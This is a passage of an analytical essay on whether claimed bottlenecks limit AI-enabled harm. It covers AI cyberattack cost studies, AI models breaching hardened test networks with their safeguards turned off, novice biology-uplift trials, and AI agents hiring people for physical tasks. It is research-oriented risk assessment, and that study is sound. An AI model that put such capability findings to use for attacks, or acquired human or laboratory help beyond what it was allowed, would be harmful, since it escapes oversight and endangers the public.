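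In 1960 a study for the US Atomic Energy Commission concluded that a small, secret centrifuge plant "would not be too difficult to build". According to Burr (2015), a historian at the National Security Archive, the study estimated that such a plant would need about four megawatts of power, compared with hundreds or perhaps thousands for a diffusion plant. Even a country with little industry might produce enough enriched uranium for a weapon in about eight years, though it would need help from an advanced country.

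Governments also tried to control access, with mixed results. In 1954 the Allied authorities occupying West Germany stopped a German firm from selling centrifuges to Brazil, but Brazil got them a few years later, after the occupation ended. In 1960 and 1961 the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to classify their centrifuge research. John McCone, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, doubted that secrecy would work but thought it "worth trying". Within about fifteen years the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole the technology, and his network later supplied it to Iran.

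Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that even developing countries may now have enough technical ability to enrich uranium. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he said he had studied 21 centrifuge programmes and concluded that the technological barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Running a research programme was still hard, and this difficulty seems to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq. But most countries that developed the ability chose not to build weapons. The small number of nuclear-armed states is therefore poor evidence that the others could not enrich uranium.

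Centrifuges made the material step cheaper, easier to hide, and feasible for more countries. They did not remove the step, because a centrifuge needs uranium to enrich.

### How much does a failed search prove?

The wartime centrifuge programme was a search for another way to enrich uranium, and it missed one that existed. Whether a failed search means much depends on how likely it was to succeed. Let p be the probability, before the search, that a bypass exists, and let d be the probability that the team would find it if it does. After the team finds nothing, the probability that a bypass exists is

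p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Suppose the probability that a bypass exists (p) is 30%, and the chance that a search would find it if it exists (d) is 50%. A failed search then lowers the probability of a bypass to about 18%. If d is 90%, it falls to about 4%. With d at 50%, a second failed search by an independent team would lower the 18% to about 10%. If the second team shares the first one's assumptions, it may miss the same bypass, so the probability would stay closer to 18%.

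The Manhattan Project spent heavily on enrichment and tried several methods, but its search for a working centrifuge depended on one laboratory, so d, the chance of finding a bypass if one exists, was probably low. If a developer reports that nobody found a bypass, it should therefore say who looked, for how long and what they stood to gain. It could estimate d by giving the same team similar problems with known bypasses and counting how many they find.

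### Costly stages in cyberattacks

In cybersecurity, "bottleneck" often means a resource-intensive phase rather than a necessary one. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind use the word for any phase that takes at least 10% of the resources an attack needs. They wanted to help defenders see where AI could reduce the resources needed for attacks.

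The researchers first put together a "basket" of typical attacks, like the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation. They drew on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real cyberattacks and on other incident records, and favoured attacks that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. The seven types they chose include phishing, malware and "zero-day" attacks, which exploit software flaws that defenders do not know about.

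Second, they looked for bottlenecks, using records of past break-ins and a survey of ten attack specialists at Google. The specialists estimated the cost of repeating thirteen major attacks from 2010 onwards, including the NotPetya malware of 2017 and the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020. They assumed an attacker with the skill of a median Google security expert and no AI tools, and estimated the working days and direct expenses for each phase. Each specialist took two attacks, so seven attacks had two estimates and six had one. A second specialist commented on each single estimate. The researchers converted the working days to dollars using a salary of $500,000 and calculated each phase's share of the total.

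| Phase | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation (preparing the attack tools) | 36% | 9 of 13 |
| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | 19% | 7 of 13 |
| Actions on objectives (such as stealing data) | 18% | 5 of 13 |
| Exploitation (using a weakness in the target) | 10% | 4 of 13 |
| Delivery (getting the tools to the target) | 8% | 4 of 13 |
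| Command and control (directing the tools remotely) | 6% | 3 of 13 |
| Installation (keeping a foothold) | 3% | 2 of 13 |

No phase was a bottleneck in every one of the thirteen attacks, and attacks had two or three bottlenecks on average. The averages are rough because a single attack can change them substantially. For example, excluding SolarWinds lowers the share for actions on objectives from 18% to 11%.

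Third, Rodriguez and colleagues chose tests for the skills that the costly phases require. They used 50 unpublished challenges in which a model must break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Fourth, they ran the tests to estimate how much a model would reduce an attacker's costs.

Gemini 2.0 Flash, an experimental Google model, solved 11 of the 50 challenges and only one of the 12 hardest. It succeeded in 40% of attempts at tasks on avoiding detection, but in only about 6% of attempts at tasks on exploiting weaknesses. It often made small errors in commands or fell back on generic strategies. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could not yet give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

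### Why a high cost does not make an attack impossible

Cost estimates like these support claims about how often attacks happen. If a phase accounts for a share s of an attack's cost and AI makes that phase free, the attack costs 1 − s times as much as before, so an attacker with a fixed budget can afford 1/(1 − s) times as many attacks. For weaponisation, where s is 0.36, that is about 1.6 times as many, or about 2.2 times as many if reconnaissance also became free. Some people who could not afford an attack before would now be able to afford one. These figures assume that nothing else changes, but defenders would probably respond.

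The same estimates cannot show that an attack is impossible, because they cover thirteen attacks that people carried out, and someone was able to perform every phase of them. If AI gives no help with a phase, that phase still costs roughly what it did in those attacks.

A step's cost is also a poor guide to whether it is necessary. Every remote attack has to reach its target, yet delivery made up only 8% of the average cost. Finding an unknown software flaw can take an expert months, but an attacker who tricks an employee into giving up a password may not need such a flaw.

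A high cost can still keep out attackers with small budgets. To base a bottleneck argument on cost, a developer would have to show that even the cheapest way to perform the step costs more than any relevant attacker can spend. That is difficult if the attackers include governments.

### How AI does on these stages in late 2026

Google models soon did much better on the same challenges. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 hardest, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 in November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro had at least ten attempts at each challenge and needed to succeed only once. It solved two of the 11 through unintended shortcuts that made them slightly easier. But it solved none of 13 new challenges that required an attack from start to finish.

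Within five months of that zero, which could have suggested that AI can perform single stages but not link them into an attack, a model linked them on a different test. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by AISI. According to Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, Mythos was also the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used set of hacking tests.

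The AI Security Institute (AISI) then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger defences, and its designers did not deliberately include a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of progress surprised AISI.

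GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of compute, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The test was in some ways easier than a real attack, because AISI had turned off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result still rules out the claim that AI models cannot link the stages of an attack on a well-defended network. It doesn't show how often real attacks will succeed, which also depends on safeguards, defenders and who wants to attack. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

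### A test for any claimed bottleneck

The Nth Country Experiment suggests a test for any claimed bottleneck. The test is to ask what would stop a skilled, well-funded group that wants to cause H and may do anything except perform S or get someone else to perform it.

- **Nothing, except that it would cost more or take longer.** S is not necessary. Its cost may still affect how many people try and how often.
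- **Someone would refuse them access.** The claim depends on that gatekeeper, so the developer should look for thefts, other suppliers and rules that are about to change.
- **Nobody knows another way.** The claim needs a date and a record of who has searched for one. If nobody has looked, P(not N) should stay high.
- **The laws of nature allow no other way.** This is the strongest answer, but the developer should check that the law rules out every route without S as the argument describes it. Physics requires uranium for a bomb, but it does not require a diffusion plant.

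## Is hands-on laboratory skill a barrier that AI advice cannot remove?

In the laboratory version of a bottleneck argument, the necessary step is hands-on work with living material. Hardly anyone disputes that making a biological weapon requires this work. The dispute is over the second premise, mainly whether a novice could do the work with an AI model's advice. Whether hired staff or robots could do it instead is a separate question.

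People who say that AI cannot supply tacit knowledge may mean that words cannot convey the skill at all, or that a novice cannot learn it in the time available. The second claim does not follow from the first, because a novice can also learn by practice. For example, nobody learns to ride a bicycle just by reading about it, but most people learn fairly quickly by trying, and good advice can help them learn faster.

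### What written instructions leave out

Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, argues that know-how has been a greater obstacle to biological weapons than access to technology. She is a biodefence specialist at George Mason University. On her account a protocol, the written procedure for an experiment, contains only what its authors could put into words. The rest of what they know is spread over several places:

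- Individuals build up personal knowledge through years of practice. They may be unaware of some of it, so passing it on takes long periods of working side by side.
- Teams develop communal knowledge that no single member fully has, and it tends to disappear when the team splits up.
- Organisations have habits, ways of reasoning and ways of dividing up work that affect how experiments turn out.

Her main example is the Soviet anthrax weapon, which a Russian institute designed and a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan was supposed to produce. The plant's staff had extensive protocols and samples, but it still took them five years to produce the weapon. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute came to work alongside them. Adapting the protocol to the plant's equipment, expertise and environment took three additional years of experiments, and the resulting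 weapon differed from the original. The Soviet smallpox weapon also needed its designers on site before another facility could make it.

Stepnogorsk is good evidence that documents can be inadequate even for the staff of a dedicated production plant. It is weaker evidence about someone with a smaller aim, because the plant was making a weapon for a superpower's arsenal. It also doesn't show which kind of help from the visitors mattered most. They could answer questions, watch people work and demonstrate techniques. An AI model can answer questions, but it sees only what users show it and cannot physically demonstrate a technique. A model might replace much of the visitors' help if it was mostly explanation, but would replace much less if it was mostly demonstration.

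Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that AI advice changes much. She argues that a novice cannot tell whether the advice is right, and that even correct advice doesn't give anyone the skill to carry it out or adapt it to a particular laboratory. She also objects that most threat assessments stop at the first stage of development. Later stages need other kinds of expertise, and people in a secret programme find it harder to learn because they have to avoid detection. These later stages make an attack less likely to succeed, but they are extra steps, so they don't support the narrower claim that laboratory skill blocks every route.

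### Can the missing steps be put into words?

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reply that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They begin with the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb in 2011. In a preprint of the paper, they count him among people who completed difficult technical tasks without formal expertise. They also look at past efforts to write down how to construct viruses. From these cases they derive "elements of success", parts of a technical project that a language model can describe, such as acquiring materials and performing procedures.

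They then questioned three models from 2024 about reconstructing a known virus and judged their guidance accurate. They concluded that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons.

The Norwegian case shows that at least one determined person could learn demanding practical work without a formal apprenticeship. It is less clear how far this applies to biology because, as Olvera points out in *Tacit Knowledge*, a trace of contamination is usually negligible in chemistry, whereas a stray microbe can multiply and ruin a culture. The conversations with the models test only whether a model can describe the work, because nobody then did the work from the description.

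Olvera thinks the hands-on work is the hard part. She compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn from someone who has done the job for years. Written instructions might say to handle a sample gently, but how gently depends on the sample and the equipment, and a novice may ruin the sample without knowing why. Her example is Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese cult whose members included doctors and microbiologists. The cult made mistakes at several stages, and when it sprayed what it believed was anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop, it harmed nobody.

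A commenter on her essay, who reports having worked with DNA, called this a slight exaggeration. The commenter argued that ordinary hand-eye coordination is enough for most of the work, that introductory chemistry courses teach students to spot common measurement errors, and that Aum Shinrikyo was unusually incompetent. Both the anonymous comment and the single case of Aum Shinrikyo are weak evidence. People with bench experience evidently disagree about how much of the skill is rare, so measuring how novices perform is more useful than gathering further testimony.

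### How long does each skill take to learn?

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and their co-authors at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, object to treating tacit knowledge as one barrier. They start from an existing division of it into three kinds. Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgement that someone could write down but usually hasn't. Somatic tacit knowledge is muscle memory and other physical skills. Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a group of people who work together.

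This division explains why some knowledge is hard to pass on, but not how long a newcomer needs to acquire it or whether a harmful project requires it. A newcomer may learn a physical skill in a few days, and a subtle judgement that may take years to learn may not be needed. Jia and colleagues therefore rank skills by learning time.

| Kind of skill | Their estimate of the time to learn it |
|---|---|
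| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They accept that the skills at the bottom of this table are real barriers, but argue that the simplest path to misuse needs only foundational skills. If so, at least one route does not require expert judgement, and a lack of it would not block every route.

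The times come from the authors' combined experience of about 60 years in the laboratory, not from an experiment. They add that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that about 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering biological systems. These figures show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but most of these people learned it from teachers, in working laboratories, with no need for secrecy.

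The table also shows where the two sides differ. Ouagrham-Gormley holds that a protocol never quite fits a new site, because water, equipment, supplies and expertise all vary. If she is right, every route requires adapting a procedure to local conditions, a skill that can take years to learn. Jia and colleagues reply that many protocols tolerate a fair amount of error. If that holds for even one harmful route, a novice may need only skills that take weeks or months to learn.

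### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on what novices can do comes from a randomised trial that Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest and longest trial of its kind.

The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the safety classifiers that developers use to block dangerous requests.

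The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Their only training was in safety. They knew the goal of each task but had to find a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives success rates for five tasks, grouped here by kind of skill. Three of the tasks, the core sequence, stood in for the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that cannot replicate by itself.

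| Kind of skill | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping cells alive and uncontaminated (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material in a sample | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference in keeping cells alive came closest to significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded at that task, compared with 63% of the others, a statistically significant difference. This comparison leaves out 25 of the people originally assigned and is one of several the researchers made, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The AI group also finished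 the cell task about six days sooner.

Completion rates don't show partial progress, so Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except the final step of assembling DNA. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

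The researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success 1.42 times as likely on a typical task of this kind (95% range 0.74 to 2.62) and 1.32 times as likely on the core sequence (95% range 0.69 to 2.35). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is more exploratory than the comparison they had registered in advance. The estimates suggest a modest benefit but do not rule out a small disadvantage.

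Many participants learned individual skills without a teacher, which is relevant to the argument about apprenticeship. At first, so few could measure liquids accurately that on the second day the researchers relaxed the standard for moving on to other tasks. By the end, about four in five had met the original standard. The researchers had expected keeping cells alive to be hard, because people usually learn sterile technique and how to recognize healthy cells from a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group kept them alive.

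Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Some tacit knowledge may therefore be easier to pick up from watching than from reading. The rating supports the idea that text teaches physical skill poorly, but it also shows that a novice can get demonstrations without a mentor.

### What nine completions can and cannot show

Only nine people finished the core sequence, four with AI and five without. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal, and two more would have put the AI group ahead.

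The researchers had expected much higher success rates than they saw: 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the observed rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Its result is therefore weak evidence against a doubling and better evidence against anything much larger.

Before the results came out, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) forecast success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The trial's results clearly contradict the 27% forecast, but not the implied effect of AI, because 27% is 2.25 times 12% and that ratio lies inside the confidence interval. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the forecasters misjudged how hard the work was than that they misjudged how much AI would help.

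People may be able to do a task even if AI gives them little uplift. A bottleneck argument requires that the step will not get done, but here five novices did all three core tasks using only the internet. The chance that someone succeeds also depends on how many people try. If each attempt has a 6% chance of success and twenty people try independently, there is about a 71% chance that at least one succeeds. So this set of tasks would not be a bottleneck even if the AI model had no effect.

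That 6% can't be read as anyone's chance of making a weapon, because the study's conditions differed from those of a real attempt. The researchers made the work easier by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some of the work, and letting participants do the tasks separately rather than as one project. But participants also had only eight weeks, could not ask another person for help, and were not allowed to study the tasks outside their sessions, so a real attempt might be easier in those ways.

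The trial may also understate what AI can do for a more skilled user. In a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote that such trials measure a model's ability combined with people's ability to use it. Two in five members of the AI group never uploaded an image, though images can help a model troubleshoot an experiment. But using AI more may not have helped, since in that group neither heavier use nor more images predicted success at keeping cells alive.

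Righetti still thinks the result lowers the risk that most experts had inferred from written tests of biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together once they had seen the trial's results and each other's forecasts. They predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. The predicted risk rises much less than the uplift, as one would expect if the forecasters thought other barriers mattered too.

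### How much of the failure was bad advice?

The AI group did worse at only one task, assembling DNA, which began with a decision that needed no manual skill. Participants had to work out which pieces would fit together and how to join them. A wrong choice would ruin the experiment however well they carried it out.

In the original analysis, this decision did not look like the problem. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, and the analysis counted 56 of those as having requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 produced the correct result, so it was natural to conclude that the other 44 had a good plan but failed at the lab work.

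Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this for SecureBio and RAND by reading the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. Many of the 56 had requested the right pieces of DNA among several, but then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 people used a wrong combination, and another four chose the right pieces but the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked.

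| | Original count | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Counted as making a workable choice | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those with a workable choice | 21% | 41% |

The success rate in the laboratory may have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%. The models often gave wrong advice, and some failures that looked like a lack of manual skill were mistakes made at a computer.

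The true figure is at most 41% and probably lower. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans acknowledge that people who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway. These people may have been weaker in general, which would make the 29 a favourable sample. Using the last attempt may also bias the figure upwards. Someone who started with a workable plan, failed through poor technique and then switched to a wrong plan would count as having chosen wrongly.

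If correct advice had given all 60 a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have assembled the DNA. That is 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet-only group, which would be a substantial uplift at one task. It would not have enabled everyone to complete the core sequence, because only 18% of the AI group produced the virus. Of the 29 people who had a workable plan, 17 still failed.

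The reanalysis supports Ouagrham-Gormley's claim that novices cannot tell when AI advice is wrong, since many of these novices went ahead with a plan that could not work. But this barrier lasts only as long as the advice is wrong. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes 2025 models made, and handle badly written questions much better. This is evidence about the quality of the advice, which a novice would still have to carry out.

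### Evidence from a smaller laboratory study

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos, the US weapons laboratory, with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five used the internet and ChatGPT o1, a model older than those in Active Site's trial, and five used the internet alone. Both groups attempted a common three-day procedure with bacteria, chosen to be safe for beginners.

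Three of the five people with AI completed it on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without. With four successes among ten people, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five with AI had succeeded. The paper gives the other group's final total as three of five, but the counts in the paper add up to two.

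Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates don't show what they could have done alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues say their study was too small for statistical conclusions, and they recommend watching how AI helps or hinders people rather than looking only for a significant difference.

In early tests, a version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. A later version seemed to solve this problem, but participants complained that its long answers slowed them down. The red button error is a small example of Ouagrham-Gormley's point about local conditions, because the model gave advice for a machine other than the one in the room. Even a beginner can notice this sort of error, unlike a wrong choice of DNA.

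### Why does AI help more at a computer?

AI helps novices much more with tasks done on a computer than with hands-on laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people biology problems to solve on a computer, some with AI models and some with only the internet. Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, ran the study with SecureBio. The eight sets of tasks ranged from multiple-choice questions to programming problems, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% range 2.63 to 6.87).

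Four of the task sets had results from experts working without AI, and novices with AI beat them on three. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this does not show that novices with AI can do everything an expert can. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, puts the novices' success rates at about 5% without AI and 17% with it. By those figures, AI roughly tripled the novices' success rate, but they still got most answers wrong.

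The study has other limitations. Ten of the participants did most of the written tasks, alternating between using AI and not using it, and everyone knew which condition they were in. A few people found some of the questions online, so the researchers stopped collecting answers early for one task set.

The participants used many of the same models as the participants in Active Site's trial, so the models are unlikely to explain why the benefit was so much larger. The tasks and the people differed, and the two figures measure different things, but the contrast supports the view that physical work limits how much advice can help. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often did better alone than novices did with their help, so the novices weren't getting everything the models could offer, perhaps because they asked poor questions or rejected good answers.

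Differences in how well people ask questions may explain an apparent conflict in the evidence. Brent and McKelvey got accurate guidance from models released in 2024, yet newer models gave bad advice to novices in the laboratory in 2025. The topics were not identical, but the people asking the questions also differed, and the reanalysis found that the quality of a question affected the 2025 models' answers. A model that can give accurate guidance can therefore still be of little help to someone who asks poor questions. Models that handle badly written questions better would help these users more, even if the users got no better at using AI.

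Earlier computer-based studies had found little benefit. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites an OpenAI experiment with 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant advantage over the internet, and a RAND exercise in which AI made no significant difference to how workable people's attack plans were. These studies used different tasks from Zhang and colleagues, so the results do not form a single trend, but they do show that a null result for one generation of models is weak evidence about the next.

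### No laboratory trial of 2026 models yet

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial of novices doing laboratory work with help from 2026 models. The September review still relied on Active Site's 2025 trial for its evidence on physical tasks. More recent evidence comes from tests of the models and reports by scientists who use them.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested whether AI agents can decide which experiment to run next. It took 20 real decisions from laboratory records, gave the agents the information available at the time, and compared their choices with the laboratory's. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often showed that they had the relevant knowledge.

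This suggests that current models are weak at some of the judgement that Jia and colleagues place at the slow end of their scale. The test may be harsh, because a laboratory's decision is not always the only sensible one and each agent tried each task only once. The result also matters less if the simplest harmful route doesn't need such judgement.

Routine work is closer to what a novice would need. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced 100 tasks in which an agent interprets raw results, including failed experiments and ambiguous images. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, though models still fall short in some areas. Jia and colleagues think it takes weeks or months to learn to recognise common failures, and an agent that can interpret poor results correctly could help a novice do this.

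Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory than elsewhere. Researchers already have basic laboratory skills, so this is only indirect evidence about novices. But it suggests that AI helps less with physical work than with computer work even when users know how to check its advice.

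Developers release new models faster than researchers can test them in trials. Active Site's trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and developers released four frontier models while it was running. Righetti proposes a new trial every six months, and he argues that the shortage of people who can run one is a bigger obstacle than money. Active Site plans to repeat its trial. In the meantime, a developer who cites the 2025 result for a 2026 model has to explain why better advice would not change the result, and the reanalysis identified a task where it might.

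A new trial could address that question by adding a third group that works from a correct plan written by an expert. If most of that group still failed, the remaining barrier would be carrying out the work, and more accurate plans from AI would do little to lower it. If most of them succeeded, the barrier in the 2025 trial would have been largely a lack of good advice, which better models can provide.

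## Can other people, service laboratories or robots do the step for the model?

A language model has no hands, so it cannot do laboratory work itself. But the harm at issue in a bottleneck argument would come from a whole project, which can also include people, machines and paid services. If any of them does the laboratory work, the step gets done. A substitute is another person, tool, service or method that does the same step.

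Some limits follow from how a model is built. Balesni and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, an early text model. Anyone who knows its architecture and training data can conclude without testing it that it cannot process audio. But a project that used GPT-2 could work with recordings if someone added a transcription program.

A highly autonomous system might also acquire such a tool by itself, as Balesni and colleagues warn. So either people or the system itself could supply a missing ability. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* mentions a harmless case of a system doing so. An AI agent helping to run a convention found that beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. The agent could do this without a body because it had a way to pay and someone was willing to take the job.

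The main substitutes for a model's missing hands are people, service laboratories and robots. (Software tools that a model trains or runs for itself depend on compute instead.)

### A skilled partner who lacks one piece

Results from novices are a poor guide to how much a model could help a trained biologist. The novices in Active Site's trial lacked nearly every skill the work required, but a trained biologist may lack only one thing, such as a workable design, and a model may be able to supply it.

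Suppose a project needs one design step and three bench steps. AI advice raises the chance of a workable design from 20% to 80% but does not help with the bench work. All the figures in this example are invented.

| | Chance of success at each bench step | Overall chance without AI | Overall chance with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 30% | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| Expert | 90% | 15% | 58% |

AI makes success four times as likely for both novices and experts. But in a trial with 77 novices in each group, about the size of Active Site's, on average fewer than one would succeed without AI and about two would succeed with it, which is too few to tell the groups apart. With 77 experts in each group, about 11 would succeed without AI and about 45 with it.

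AI could also matter less to experts than to novices. An expert may be able to work out the design alone or ask a colleague, and there are far fewer experts than novices. To learn whether AI matters less to experts, researchers would have to test skilled people who each lack a particular piece of knowledge.

OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an experiment that divided the work roughly this way. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, chose a routine, harmless procedure for copying DNA. GPT-5 proposed changes to its first stage, eight to ten at a time, and scientists carried them out and uploaded the results. After five rounds, and one batch of 13 changes to the second stage, the best combination produced 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of DNA. The scientists answered clarifying questions but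 otherwise gave the model no guidance.

Most of the gain came from one simple change to the second stage, which improved the result 36-fold by itself. Many of the apparent improvements to the first stage shrank when the scientists retested them. The experiment had no comparison group of scientists working without GPT-5, so it does not measure uplift, but it shows that a model can contribute useful ideas to laboratory work when skilled people do all the physical steps.

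The cost of a skilled partner is hard to estimate because it can range from nothing for a colleague to a full salary for a specialist. Whether partners help depends on their own judgement and on the institution whose laboratory they use. They also need time to do the work, and they can fail if it is outside their specialism.

### People hired for single tasks

A project without a skilled partner can try to hire help. RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets people and AI agents post paid tasks. The customer picks a worker, checks the proof that the task is done and releases the payment. RentAHuman advertises more than 787,000 profiles, though a profile shows only that someone signed up.

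In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined 303 listings from the site's first weeks. The median pay was $25 per worker. Many people wanted the work, with a median of 29 applications per listing, but little of it seems to have been done. Customers had marked only 37 listings as completed, and 35 of those showed no positions filled.

About a third of the listings had come through channels meant for software rather than through the website. People can use those channels too, so AI agents were not necessarily acting alone in those cases. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) covers 779 tasks from the end of May, almost all of them on RentAHuman. Of these, 676 were labelled as having a human customer and 72 as having an agent or bot as the customer. The labels come from users or the platform, and outsiders cannot verify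 them. In February the site had labelled 300 of the 303 listings as human, including every one that came through the software channels.

In *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026), the site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, similarly says that people who run or use agents post most of the listings, and that the jobs are basic because the company is concentrating on tasks anyone can do. A Hungarian artist paid someone $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign about having been hired by an AI. Another listing offered about $10 for walking in circles outside Porto City Hall for ten minutes. About half of the tasks in YeckehZaare's sample required some physical action.

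*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent that hires people gains "all the physical capabilities a human actor has access to". This is plausible for driving, carrying or taking photographs, but much less plausible for laboratory work, because a worker hired for $25 would probably be no more skilled than the novices in Active Site's trial. For skilled work, the agent would have to find someone with the skill, agree on a price and check the result.

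The Debrief, citing *Nature*, reports that a small group of scientists have offered specialised skills on the site. But a scientist is better placed than an untrained worker to recognise dangerous work and refuse it.

The marketplace and its workers control access, but most of the visible checks are on workers. Nearly a third of the tasks in YeckehZaare's sample included a request for workers to prove their identity, but workers had no reliable way to tell whether the customer was a person or a program. JURIST's legal commentary *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that contract and labour laws were not written for a hiring party that no legal system recognises as a person. It is therefore unclear who would be responsible for a task that an agent posted by itself.

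### What people did in the GPT-5 experiment

A service laboratory sells skilled work, so the customer doesn't have to recruit anyone. The strongest evidence on what a model can do with one comes from OpenAI's experiment with Ginkgo Bioworks, in which GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a harmless test protein and Ginkgo's robots tested them. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, report a cost of $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the best published method, which is the 40% reduction OpenAI announced in February 2026.

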